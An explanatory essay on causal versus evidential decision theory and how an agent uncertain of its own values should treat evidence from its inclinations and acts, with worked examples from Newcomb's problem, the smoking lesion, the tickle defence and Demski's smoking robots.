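# Acting on evidence about one's own values under causal decision theory

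## What does causal decision theory say, and how can an agent be unsure of its own values?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. It describes the agent by its credences (how likely it thinks various possibilities are) and its values (what it ultimately cares about). Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s as a rival to evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news.

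People are often unsure what they value, though textbook cases usually assume that the agent knows. Suppose Ruth is unsure whether she values solitude. She would describe herself as fairly sociable, but over the past few months she has noticed that she keeps declining invitations. She is deciding whether to take a year's lease on a remote cottage, which would suit someone who values solitude and make anyone else miserable. The declined invitations look relevant to that decision. Signing the lease would also be evidence that she values solitude, but it is less clear that this evidence should count, because signing a lease does not make anyone value solitude.

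### The two formulas

Both theories score an act by a weighted average of how good its possible outcomes are. They differ over the weights.

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) · u(A, K)

EDT: V(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) · u(A, S)

A is an act open to the agent. Each K is a state, a way the world may be that the agent's present act does not influence, and exactly one K is true. A state must be detailed enough that, together with the act, it fixes how good the outcome is, or how good it is on average where chance plays a part. P is the agent's credence, from 0 to 1. The utility function u represents the agent's values by giving each outcome a number, so u(A, K) is the number for doing A when K is true. Σ_K means summing the product over every K.

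In the EDT formula, P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). Here too, exactly one S is true, but the act may influence which one.

David Lewis defended the CDT formula in *Causal decision theory* (1981). For Lewis, each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Brian Skyrms used the same formula but took each K to describe the relevant factors outside the agent's influence at the time of decision. Gallow proves in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two versions give every act the same score under fairly mild assumptions about chance. Skyrms's version is more convenient for questions about self-knowledge, since an agent's present act plainly can't influence its present values.

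An agent has to choose the states with some care. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass or fail her exam, and that in both cases she would rather not have studied. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. Her mistake is to treat passing as a state when it depends on whether she studies. Schwarz corrects this with conditional credences, as in EDT. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't, so studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

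CDT can reach the same figures by redescribing the states. Suppose she assigns a probability of 20% to "I would pass either way", 70% to "I would pass only if I studied" and 10% to "I would fail either way". Studying then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. The theories agree in ordinary cases like this one, but they disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not influence.

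### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of that sort comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor guessed what she would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it guessed she would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent knows all of this.

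| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

V(opaque box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So under EDT she should leave the thousand behind. Under CDT the contents of the opaque box are a state, because nothing she does now will put money in or take it out. Let p be her credence that the million is there:

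U(opaque box only) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Under CDT, taking both boxes wins by exactly 1,000 whatever the value of p, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. Under EDT, the choice depends on that accuracy, and anything above 50.05% favours leaving the thousand.

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. Those who would take one box point out that people who do so nearly always leave with a million. Schwarz gives the usual reply by comparing this to air travel, where business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket won't make anyone rich. He also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows the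 advice without hearing it.

We don't need to settle the dispute to ask what a causal decision theorist should make of self-knowledge, which already plays a part in Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the natural explanation of the predictor's success when the agent is rational, which is that her beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. Her choice is evidence about what is in the box because it is evidence about those beliefs and desires.

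### The smoking lesion

A medical case from Isaacs and Levinstein's *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* (2024) makes that common cause explicit. The case goes back through Andy Egan to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a single underlying condition tends to cause both. (Many writers make the condition a genetic lesion, so the case is known as the Smoking Lesion.) Once one knows whether a person has the condition, learning that the person smokes gives no further evidence about cancer. Whether or not she is going to get cancer, Susan would rather smoke than not. Should she smoke?

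The medicine is false, of course. Schwarz traces the common-cause story to tobacco companies in the 1950s, who hoped that people who believed it would keep smoking. His numbers show that under EDT they should quit all the same. Smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. Then:

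V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

Let p be Susan's credence that she will get cancer. Smoking does not affect whether she gets cancer, so CDT uses the same p for both options. Smoking scores 1 − 10p and abstaining scores −10p, so smoking is better by 1 at every value of p, just as taking both boxes was better by 1,000.

If the condition makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, then smoking is evidence of the condition only because it is evidence of the desire. If Susan already knew about her desire, she would learn nothing more about the condition from smoking. This observation is the basis of the tickle defence of EDT. The usual statement of the case stipulates that Susan prefers smoking but not that she knows this, and if she doesn't, smoking could still give her evidence that she has the condition.

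### Choosing by values one cannot identify

Isaacs and Levinstein think that everyone is unsure of their own values to some degree. They borrow a term from Timothy Williamson, who calls a condition luminous if an agent can know that it holds whenever it does. Williamson argued that no interesting condition is luminous. Isaacs and Levinstein apply this to an agent's credences, utilities and even the list of acts open to the agent.

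In one of their everyday examples, someone thinks she wants to lose weight more than she wants a snack, and is surprised to find herself eating another cookie. In another, someone thinks he cares more about being faithful than about a fling, and then has an affair. Behavioural economists often study what people choose rather than what they say they want, because the two often differ.

These examples are good evidence that people mispredict their own choices, but weaker evidence that people are wrong about their values, since the dieter may really care more about her weight and give in anyway. Isaacs and Levinstein also observe that nobody can tell a credence of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358 by introspection, but errors that small will rarely change a decision. The cases that matter involve greater uncertainty, like Ruth's, where the agent cannot tell which of two things she cares about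 more.

An opponent might object that people's conscious judgments are transparent to them, since a person can hardly overlook her own credence if it is just the number she arrives at on reflection. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this covers, at best, people who have finished reflecting, and that many choices come from snap judgments. To rule out self-ignorance altogether, people would have to be certain of their own credences and utilities under all conditions, even when hurried or confused, which is very hard to believe.

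Ruth can choose by her values even if she does not know what they are. In both formulas, her values enter through u, while her beliefs about them enter through P, along with all her other beliefs. P doesn't have to assign probability 1 to the right u. Isaacs and Levinstein build this into their model by giving the agent a utility function u_ω and credences c_ω for each possible world ω. An agent in world ω scores her acts with u_ω, even if c_ω spreads probability over worlds in which she values other things.

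Suppose Ruth's utility function assigns 6 to a quiet evening and 4 to a party, so she stays in. If asked which she cares about more, she might honestly say there's a fifty-fifty chance it's the quiet evening. Her utilities produced her choice, and this belief about them played no part in it.

The essay *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes imaginary robots that work this way. Each robot has an epistemic module, which holds its beliefs about the world but has no information about the robot's utility function, and a decision module, which uses those beliefs and the utility function to calculate the value of each act. The robots have no introspection, so the epistemic module cannot observe this calculation. A robot always acts on its utilities but can learn about them only from what it does. The essay concedes that this is a bad way to build an agent but defends it as a fair model of one aspect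 of human ignorance about values.

An agent who cannot identify her utilities cannot always tell which act CDT recommends, since the recommendation depends on them. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this drawback because they think a norm can apply to people who find it hard to follow. They also propose a rule, self-confident decision theory, that uses facts about the agent which she cannot identify.

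### What a utility function is

What Ruth is ignorant of depends on what one takes a utility function to be. On a realist reading, it measures the strength of her desires, which exists in her mind whether or not anyone measures it and helps cause her preferences. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, defines realism about credences along these lines, and the definition extends easily to utilities. Ruth's ignorance is easy to describe on this reading. She desires solitude but is unsure how strongly, much as she might be unsure of her blood pressure.

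The other reading, which Elliott calls constructivism, starts from preferences. It relies on representation theorems, according to which, if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities match those preferences. One condition is transitivity, which means that an agent who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. On this reading, having a utility function just means having preferences that can be represented this way.

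The realist and constructivist readings can disagree about the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose evidence has led him to a 40% degree of belief that a coin will land heads, but who is so confused about bets that he bets as if the probability were 60%. The constructivist assigns him a probability of 60% because that fits his bets, while the realist assigns him the 40% he actually believes. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically side with the realist and economists with the constructivist. He thinks the realist reading is better for describing how people choose, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the constructivist reading.

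On the preference-based reading, no quantity lies behind Ruth's preferences, so she could only be wrong about the preferences themselves. That is possible if a preference is a tendency to choose one thing over another. She may never have had to choose between a cottage and a flat in town, and may not know which she would pick. But then she is unsure what she would do, rather than what makes her do it.

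A realist treats the declined invitations as effects of the agent's values, and so as evidence of them. A constructivist who equates preference with choice treats them as part of what having those values amounts to. On the constructivist's view, it is awkward to hold the agent's values fixed while asking what would happen if she chose otherwise, because choosing otherwise would be a small part of having different values.

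Constructivists can soften this. Some treat a preference as an overall comparative evaluation, and Isaacs and Levinstein note that a person could make such an evaluation without being aware of it. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* argues that even a behavioural interpretation leaves room to infer deeper desires from a pattern of preferences. Both approaches, like realism, allow for something underlying a person's choices. Isaacs and Levinstein lean towards realism. They think it is at least a good model of certain artificial agents, such as those that learn by reinforcement and represent the reward they pursue as an explicit number.

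### From values to act

If the realist is right, Ruth's values stand at the head of a causal chain:

values → disposition → act → outcome

A disposition is a standing tendency to feel, decide or act in a certain way. If Ruth does value solitude, that value disposes her to feel relieved when plans are cancelled and to turn down invitations. On a particular evening, this tendency leads her to refuse an invitation, which results in a quiet night and perhaps an offended friend. Because an effect can be evidence of its cause, her refusal can be evidence that she values solitude, even though it does not cause her to value it.

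How much an action reveals about an agent's values depends on what else could have caused it. For example, people may also decline an invitation because they are shy or tired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as standard the view that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent does, but adds that this view is controversial.

Ruth may notice a disposition before she chooses. Suppose her credence that she values solitude starts at 0.5, and she thinks that a lover of solitude would decline a given invitation nine times in ten and anyone else three times in ten. One refusal raises her credence to 0.75. A second raises it to 0.9, provided that the two refusals are independent given her values. If she was ill that week, the second adds much less. Feelings can also be evidence. A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* imagines a person who does not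 know whether he is good or evil, and who gets a warm feeling at the thought of something that only a good person would enjoy. He takes the feeling as evidence that he is good, and he has this evidence before he acts.

Signing the lease would also be evidence about Ruth's values. People who love solitude are more likely than others to sign, so this would further raise her credence that she loves solitude, but only once she had signed or at least made up her mind. EDT counts this evidence in advance, since it uses P(S | A), her credence on the supposition that she signs. CDT uses P(K), her credence without that supposition, so it leaves the evidence out.

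Her willingness to change her goals can also be evidence of what she values now. Suppose a friend offers her training that would reliably make her care about company. If she were eager to enrol, that would suggest she already cares about company, or about being a sociable person. Someone who prized solitude for its own sake would have a reason to refuse. In this case, the act does influence her later values.

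CDT therefore has to treat present and later values differently. Ruth's present values already influence her choice, and neither signing nor refusing can change them, so they belong in K, along with the contents of Newcomb's opaque box and Susan's medical condition. If her act affects the values she will have next year, those later values belong with the outcomes. *Causal Decision Theory is false* starts from the same observation, that under CDT only an act's effects matter, not its causes. It objects to the theory by constructing a case in which CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose.

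But the formula weights each K by P(K), Ruth's credence that K describes how things stand, including what she values. Her actions tonight won't change what she values tonight, but what she notices can change her beliefs about it. Which signs from further down the chain may she use to revise P(K) before she compares her options, and can noticing one change what she ought to do?

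## Should an inclination noticed before choosing change the choice?

An inclination noticed before choosing should change the choice if it is evidence about something that affects how well an act would turn out. CDT lets an agent learn from anything she observes before she acts, including her own inclinations, although it restricts how a link between an act and a state can count in favour of the act.

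### Ruth and the retreat

Suppose Ruth starts out more doubtful than before, with a credence of only 0.2 that she values solitude. She is considering a week's retreat that costs 5. It is worth 20 to someone who values solitude and nothing to anyone else, and staying at home is worth 0. (The numbers measure how satisfying the week would be. Ruth wants a satisfying week in any case, so whether she values solitude is simply a fact about her that settles what the retreat would do for her.) The expected value of buying is

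0.2 × 20 − 5 = −1

so under CDT she should stay at home. The retreat is worth its price only if her credence is above 0.25.

An invitation arrives, and Ruth notices how much she wants to decline it. She thinks this inclination has a probability of 0.9 if she values solitude and 0.1 if she doesn't. By Bayes' theorem,

P(values solitude | inclination) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

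The expected value of buying is now 0.69 × 20 − 5, or about +8.8, so under CDT she should buy. The inclination is evidence that she values solitude even though it didn't cause her to, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever it didn't cause.

If Ruth had looked for the inclination and found nothing, her credence would have dropped to about 0.03 and the value of buying to about −4.5. Looking is worth about 2.3 in expectation, because she has a 26% chance of finding the inclination and gaining 8.8, and otherwise she stays at home and loses nothing. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, requires such looking. Huttegger (2023) reports in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Joyce considers a choice fully rational only if the agent makes it from a maximally informed state of mind.

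The inclination might still be weak evidence. If Ruth is so shy that she would want to decline seven times in ten even without valuing solitude, noticing the inclination only raises her credence that she values it to 0.24, and she should stay at home after all.

CDT does ignore the evidence that buying would itself provide, as it did with the lease. Suppose that, before noticing anything, Ruth thinks people with the inclination buy the retreat with probability 0.8 and people without it with probability 0.1, whatever they value. Her credence that she values solitude, given that she buys, is 0.52. EDT uses that figure, values buying at about +5.4 and recommends it, although Ruth has learned nothing new about herself. CDT uses her unconditional credence of 0.2 and gets −1. Lewis complained that noncausal decision theory commends an irrational policy of managing the news, and EDT's advice here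 looks like an example.

### The tickle defence

EDT and CDT disagree here only because Ruth has overlooked her inclination. Once she notices it, her credence that she values solitude given that she buys is

(0.18 × 0.8) / (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

which is what the inclination alone gave her. The 0.8 cancels, because among people with the inclination those who value solitude are no likelier to buy than anyone else. The inclination screens off the purchase from her values, so EDT and CDT both put the retreat at +8.8. If she looks and finds no inclination, they both put it at −4.5.

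Ellery Eells turned this observation into a general defence of EDT in the early 1980s. The "tickle defence" is named after an imaginary version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her left little finger whenever the million is in the opaque box. An agent who can check for the tickle learns nothing more about the box from her own choice. Real agents seldom have such a convenient signal, but Eells argued that a rational agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", which is a proposition describing her beliefs and desires. He assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best.

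Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in probabilities. Let C be the hidden cause, T the metatickle, A the act and S the state the agent cares about. If C affects A only through her beliefs and desires, then once these are given, C makes no difference to how likely the act is:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so the act makes no difference to how likely the cause is:

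P(C | A & T) = P(C | T)

And if the act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, then

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

If an agent is certain of T, her credences already reflect it, so her P(S | A) equals P(S). EDT then gives each state the same weight as CDT does. In the smoking lesion case, Susan can therefore rationally smoke under either theory once she knows how much she wants to.

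Eells needed a further assumption, because a hidden cause might change how a person decides as well as what she believes and wants. A gene could make people impulsive, for example. Khan quotes Eells's answer that the agent believes her training and whatever else made her rational will overwhelm any such influence. That may be true of someone deciding in a quiet moment whether to smoke, but it is harder to believe of the people in Isaacs and Levinstein's examples, who surprise themselves by what they do.

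Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard form of EDT, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning common causes. He observed that people act on the credences and desires they have at the end of deliberation. He thought that by then they can anticipate their choice well enough that making it gives them no further news.

### Faint feelings and hidden causes

Lewis accepted part of the tickle defence. In a passage Huttegger quotes, Lewis grants that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also apply to partly rational agents, who can face one because something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or because they may be unable to tell exactly how strong those beliefs and desires are.

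Poor introspection is enough to make CDT and EDT disagree again. Suppose Ruth has only a vague sense of her inclination, and would have that sense with probability 0.8 if the inclination were there and 0.2 if it weren't. The vague sense raises her credence that she values solitude from 0.2 to 0.42. Buying the retreat would raise it further, to 0.64, because it would help confirm the inclination. If the retreat cost 10 instead of 5, buying would score −1.7 under CDT and +2.8 under EDT.

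Huttegger has two replies to Lewis. The first is that every normative theory idealises. CDT asks people to weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which most of them can't do either, so the fair comparison is between the best versions of the two theories. The second, which comes from Robert Stalnaker, is that it is unclear how anyone could act on beliefs she can't access by introspection. Stalnaker added that this access needn't be conscious, since people can have unconscious beliefs about their unconscious beliefs. These are reasonable points about how to compare theories, but they don't help Ruth, who lacks the self-knowledge that the best version of EDT requires.

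Other causes of a choice can't be felt at all. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes a man in a cinema who badly wants popcorn but has decided not to go and get any, because he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn available. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will almost certainly go if the signal works on him and stay in his seat if it doesn't. His going would therefore be excellent evidence that there was popcorn.

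Sobel gives no exact figures, but suppose the man's credence that there is popcorn is 0.01, and 0.9 conditional on his going. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there isn't, and staying is worth about 0. Going then has an expected value of 8 under EDT and −9.8 under CDT. CDT is surely right here, since he has every reason to think he would come back with nothing.

The case is especially awkward for Eells because Sobel grants his assumption that deliberation eventually makes acts and states independent. The man works out that going scores higher under EDT, so he becomes more confident that he will go and that there is popcorn. By the time his act gives him no further evidence, he is nearly sure that there is popcorn whatever he does, and under EDT he still goes to the lobby.

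This couldn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better whether or not the million is there. EDT therefore recommends it as long as the choice is not evidence about the million. Neither the popcorn case nor Ruth's has an option that is better in every state. The retreat is a good purchase if Ruth values solitude and a bad one if she doesn't, so she needs the right credence about her values, not just one that her choice would leave unchanged.

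A hidden cause can also act after deliberation is over. Suppose the man makes a final decision to stay in his seat but then walks to the lobby anyway. That would be strong evidence that the signal had flashed, even though he already knew what he had decided. Cases like this also count against Jeffrey's later proposal that one should make only ratifiable choices. Bas van Fraassen suggested a similar case about two prisoners, in which whatever might stop one from confessing after he had decided to would probably stop the other too. Sobel finds that far-fetched, because the accidents and strokes that prevent people from carrying out their decisions don't usually come in pairs. But the general idea isn't far-fetched. Ruth might decide against the retreat and then book it at two in the morning. If people who love solitude are more prone to such lapses, the booking would be evidence that she loves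 solitude, beyond any evidence she had from her decision.

### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how deliberating gives an agent the self-knowledge their arguments relied on. Brian Skyrms tried to model this process for Newcomb's problem and found that deliberation often fails to make EDT agree with CDT.

Call the difference between P(million | one box) and P(million | both boxes) the gap. If utility equals dollars, then under EDT

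V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

so taking one box scores higher for as long as the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that a deliberating agent grows more confident that she will take whichever option currently scores higher. To capture Eells's idea, he also assumed that the gap closes as she becomes certain of either choice. An agent who starts out undecided has a large gap, so she leans towards one box. As she leans further the gap narrows, until it reaches 0.001 and the two options tie. There she stops, almost sure that she will take one box but not quite. Only an agent who was already close to certain of taking both boxes ends up taking both.

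Huttegger keeps the first assumption and replaces the second. In his model, the gap closes as deliberation goes on, whichever way the agent is leaning. When the options tie, she keeps examining her attitudes, the gap falls below 0.001, and taking both boxes becomes the better option. She ends up certain that she will take both. Huttegger argues that a tie is a poor reason to stop deliberating if one's choice still seems to carry information about what is in the box. He also shows that even a slight narrowing of the gap moves the agent away from Skyrms's resting point. The result doesn't depend on exactly how fast her credences change, and the gap needn't close completely.

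Eells had his own answer to Skyrms, in which an agent who feels some urgency about acting avoids states of indecision. Huttegger objects that this makes the choice depend on whether the agent is a procrastinator, which isn't part of evidential decision theory.

The gap may not close, because an agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she could ever find out by reflection. Huttegger sees nothing irrational in that belief. If the gap stays above 0.001 for her, EDT will still favour one box. He therefore limits his reconciliation to agents who act "with integrity", meaning that their choices come entirely from their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. An agent who suspects that hidden motives are steering her doesn't qualify. She should still take both boxes under CDT, though Huttegger remarks that she may then be choosing correctly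 for the wrong reasons.

Integrity isn't always enough, as Khan shows by applying the model to a case called Death in Damascus. Tereza can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting her, will be waiting in one of the two cities. Survival is worth 10 to her and fleeing costs 1. Write p for the probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and q for the probability that he is there if she flees. Under EDT,

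V(stay) = 10p

V(flee) = 9(1 − q) − q = 9 − 10q

so staying scores higher whenever p + q is above 0.9. Suppose Tereza starts with p = 0.01 and q = 0.99. If deliberation brings the two together at their average, both end at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and she becomes certain that she will stay. If it instead brought q all the way down to p, both would end at 0.01 and she would flee. Some versions of CDT recommend neither, and would have her flee with a probability of 0.474 if she has a chance device to decide it. The model could match that figure only if deliberation followed a very particular route.

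Much the same could happen to Ruth. Before she notices her inclination, her credence that she values solitude is 0.52 if she buys and 0.08 if she doesn't. If those two credences converged on their midpoint, 0.30, they would be above the 0.25 she needs, so under EDT she would buy the retreat without having learned anything about herself. Self-examination would have moved her credence to 0.69 or 0.03, depending on what she found.

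### When there is no hidden cause to correct for

The tickle defence corrects for what statisticians call a confounder, a common cause that makes an act and an outcome correlated even though the act has no effect on the outcome. Vassend (2022) argues in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that EDT can't always imitate CDT by making such corrections.

Vassend's example is a computer that usually works well but occasionally freezes. The owner knows nothing about repairs and there is no shop nearby. She should obviously leave it alone, and Vassend thinks she can see this from the claims that leaving it alone won't affect the probability that it works and that tinkering with it will lower that probability.

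He models such systems with a part U that the owner can't touch and a part X that she can. The machine works if and only if their settings match. Suppose U is equally likely to be in either of two settings and X normally follows it 90% of the time, so the machine works with probability 0.9. If the owner forces X into one setting, it stops following U and matches it only half the time, so tinkering lowers the probability that the machine works from 0.9 to 0.5.

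In EDT the two claims conflict. The overall probability that the machine works has to be an average of its probabilities given each act, weighted by how likely each act is. If the owner might tinker, the average is less than 0.9, and then leaving the machine alone raises the probability above the average instead of leaving it unaffected. Nor is there a confounder between her act and the outcome to correct for. (The conflict does depend on there being some chance that she tinkers, a condition that Vassend's proof skips over. An owner who was certain to leave the machine alone could accept both claims.)

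CDT can accept both claims. Vassend uses a version of the theory that treats an act as an intervention, which sets some part of a causal system and cuts that part off from its usual causes. Leaving the machine alone involves no intervention, so all the probabilities stay the same.

EDT still gives the right advice, because 0.9 is more than 0.5, and Vassend admits this. He objects that EDT can't represent the owner's good reason for following that advice. If her computer has failed about once every three weeks, she will want to give it a two-thirds chance of getting through next week, without first estimating how likely she is to meddle with it. An evidentialist could reply that EDT is only a rule for using conditional probabilities, and that people may arrive at them however they like, including by causal reasoning. Vassend answers that the theories would then hardly differ. So the case counts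 against EDT as an account of why an act is best, but it doesn't produce a new disagreement about what to do.

### Does an inclination express a value instead of indicating it?

All of this treats Ruth's inclination as a symptom of what she values. A constructivist might object that the inclination is part of valuing solitude, in which case it seems wrong to ask how reliable it is as evidence.

A 2026 essay on philosophical method, *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, distinguishes intuitions that serve as predictors from normative expressions, which convey how compelling someone finds a principle or judgment. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is better is a good predictor because the grandmaster has studied many positions and learned from wins and losses, whereas a beginner's feeling is weak evidence. But it would be bizarre to dismiss a person's confidence in the law of noncontradiction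 because she has never experienced worlds where contradictions are true. The essay calls it a category error to ask whether such an intuition is reliable.

Ruth's inclination could express a value or serve as a predictor. It expresses a value if a week alone strikes her as worth having for its own sake. She uses it as a predictor if she notices that she keeps wanting to turn people down and wonders what this implies about how she would find the retreat. The worked example needs only the predictor, since 0.9 and 0.1 measure reliability. An urge to decline invitations is also more naturally read as a predictor, because shyness or a bad week could produce it just as well.

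Suppose the objection is right, and Ruth has the inclination if and only if she values solitude. Then the two probabilities are 1 and 0, and noticing the inclination raises her credence that she values solitude to 1. The retreat is then worth 20 − 5 = 15, so she has more reason to buy it than before. The objection removes her uncertainty but gives her no reason to ignore the inclination.

In the discussion below the essay, its author says that people know what they value and can introspect it directly. Isaacs and Levinstein would disagree. The remark is about bedrock attitudes, such as the view that suffering is bad, other things being equal, but many claims people make about their values also contain a prediction. Someone who values solitude and expects to still value it after years of reflection could be wrong about that expectation.

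Ruth may also have a strong feeling that she ought to buy the retreat. A companion essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that such a feeling isn't itself a reason to choose anything. Judging that one should choose an act means judging that there are decisive reasons for it, and those reasons must justify the choice. In the essay's example, someone plays an unfamiliar dice game because playing seems intuitively right, then concludes that the winning outcomes must be more likely than the losing ones. Ruth would make the same mistake if she raised her credence that she values solitude just to justify a purchase she had already settled on. She also shouldn't add a bonus to the 8.8 for her urge to buy. The urge can count as evidence about her values, but then it belongs in P(K) with the rest of her evidence.

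The essay says that a feeling about what to do might point to good reasons that one can't yet put into words. But it argues that trusting the feeling requires grounds, such as plenty of feedback on similar questions or a record of past guesses that turned out well, and that philosophers probably have neither for the hardest problems of decision theory. Ruth has better grounds, because she has turned down many invitations and remembers whether she enjoyed the evenings that followed. If she felt an urge to join a silent religious order, she would have much less to go on and should treat that urge as much weaker evidence.

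## What should an agent do if only its own acts reveal what it values?

Ruth had feelings and memories to consult before she chose. An agent without either might learn what it values only by seeing what it does. Under CDT this evidence always comes too late to guide the choice, because CDT uses the credences the agent has before it acts. Under EDT the agent can use the evidence in advance, by considering what each act would reveal. But in one case EDT makes such an agent lose 10 units of utility for no benefit, and in another CDT does the same. Part of the problem may be how both theories combine an agent's beliefs about its values with the values themselves.

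### Why the usual smoking lesion is ill-posed

Abram Demski wrote *Smoking Lesion Steelman* in 2017 to find out whether decision theory needs causal reasoning. Newcomb's problem is awkward to use as an argument that it does, because people who take one box end up richer. The smoking lesion problem doesn't have that drawback, so it has become a popular argument for causal decision theory (CDT). But Demski thinks the usual version is ill-posed because its assumptions conflict.

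In the usual version, people with the medical condition are more likely to smoke. If everyone follows EDT and hears that smoking is correlated with cancer, they all abstain, whether or not they have the condition. But then smoking isn't correlated with cancer among them, so under EDT none of them has a reason to abstain. An EDT agent in this case therefore has to decide using a statistic that a population of EDT agents wouldn't produce.

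The statistic might come from other people. *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests that the stated probabilities may describe people who choose without thinking about either theory, and that readers sense that the correlation doesn't apply to someone who does. Susan could then accept the statistic and deny that it applies to her. A comment on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that if the lesion doesn't affect people's reasoning, a decision to smoke that results from reasoning isn't correlated with cancer. If it does affect their reasoning, they may be unable to carry out some of the strategies that the theories recommend.

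In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of a chapter by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, Schwarz describes one way to repair the case. Suppose the condition causes a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has a weak desire at most. People with the condition will then smoke even if they follow EDT, so the correlation survives. Now take someone who doesn't have the condition but can't tell how strong her desire is. She would slightly prefer to smoke, but smoking would be terrible news, so she should abstain under EDT but smoke under CDT.

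Schwarz sees nothing wrong with this story, but he isn't fully convinced that it is coherent. The story works only if she doesn't know her own desires, since if she knew that her desire was weak, she would know that she didn't have the condition. Demski's repair explicitly assumes the same kind of ignorance.

### The smoking robots

Demski uses the robots from earlier, whose utility functions drive their choices but are hidden from their beliefs. Half are smoke-lovers, which assign +10 to smoking. The rest are non-smoke-lovers, which don't care about smoking itself but assign it −1 because of the expense. Every robot assigns −100 to its own destruction.

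A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers. The hunter destroys every robot on the list, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the others alone. The robots know all this but can't see the list, so a robot can't work out from its serial number whether it is a smoke-lover.

| Robot | Act | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | Smoke | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover | Abstain | −100 | 0 |
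| Non-smoke-lover | Smoke | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover | Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Half of these outcomes never happen, because the hunter never spares a smoke-lover or destroys a non-smoke-lover. They still matter to the calculation, since a smoke-lover thinks it might be a non-smoke-lover, in which case the hunter would spare it. The smoke-lover scores that possibility with its real utility function, which assigns +10 to smoking and surviving.

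Under CDT, a smoke-lover's credence that the hunter will destroy it is 0.5 whatever it does:

U(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

U(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

The smoke-loving robot therefore smokes, and smoking would score 10 higher than abstaining at any other credence too. For a robot that doesn't love smoking, smoking scores −51 and abstaining −50, so it abstains. Each robot acts in line with its values without knowing what they are.

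Under EDT, the scores depend on how often each kind of robot smokes, because that determines how much smoking reveals. Demski assumes that the robots explore, meaning they occasionally try an act at random. Let ε be the small probability that a robot smokes for this reason. Non-smoke-lovers have no other reason to smoke, so they smoke with probability ε.

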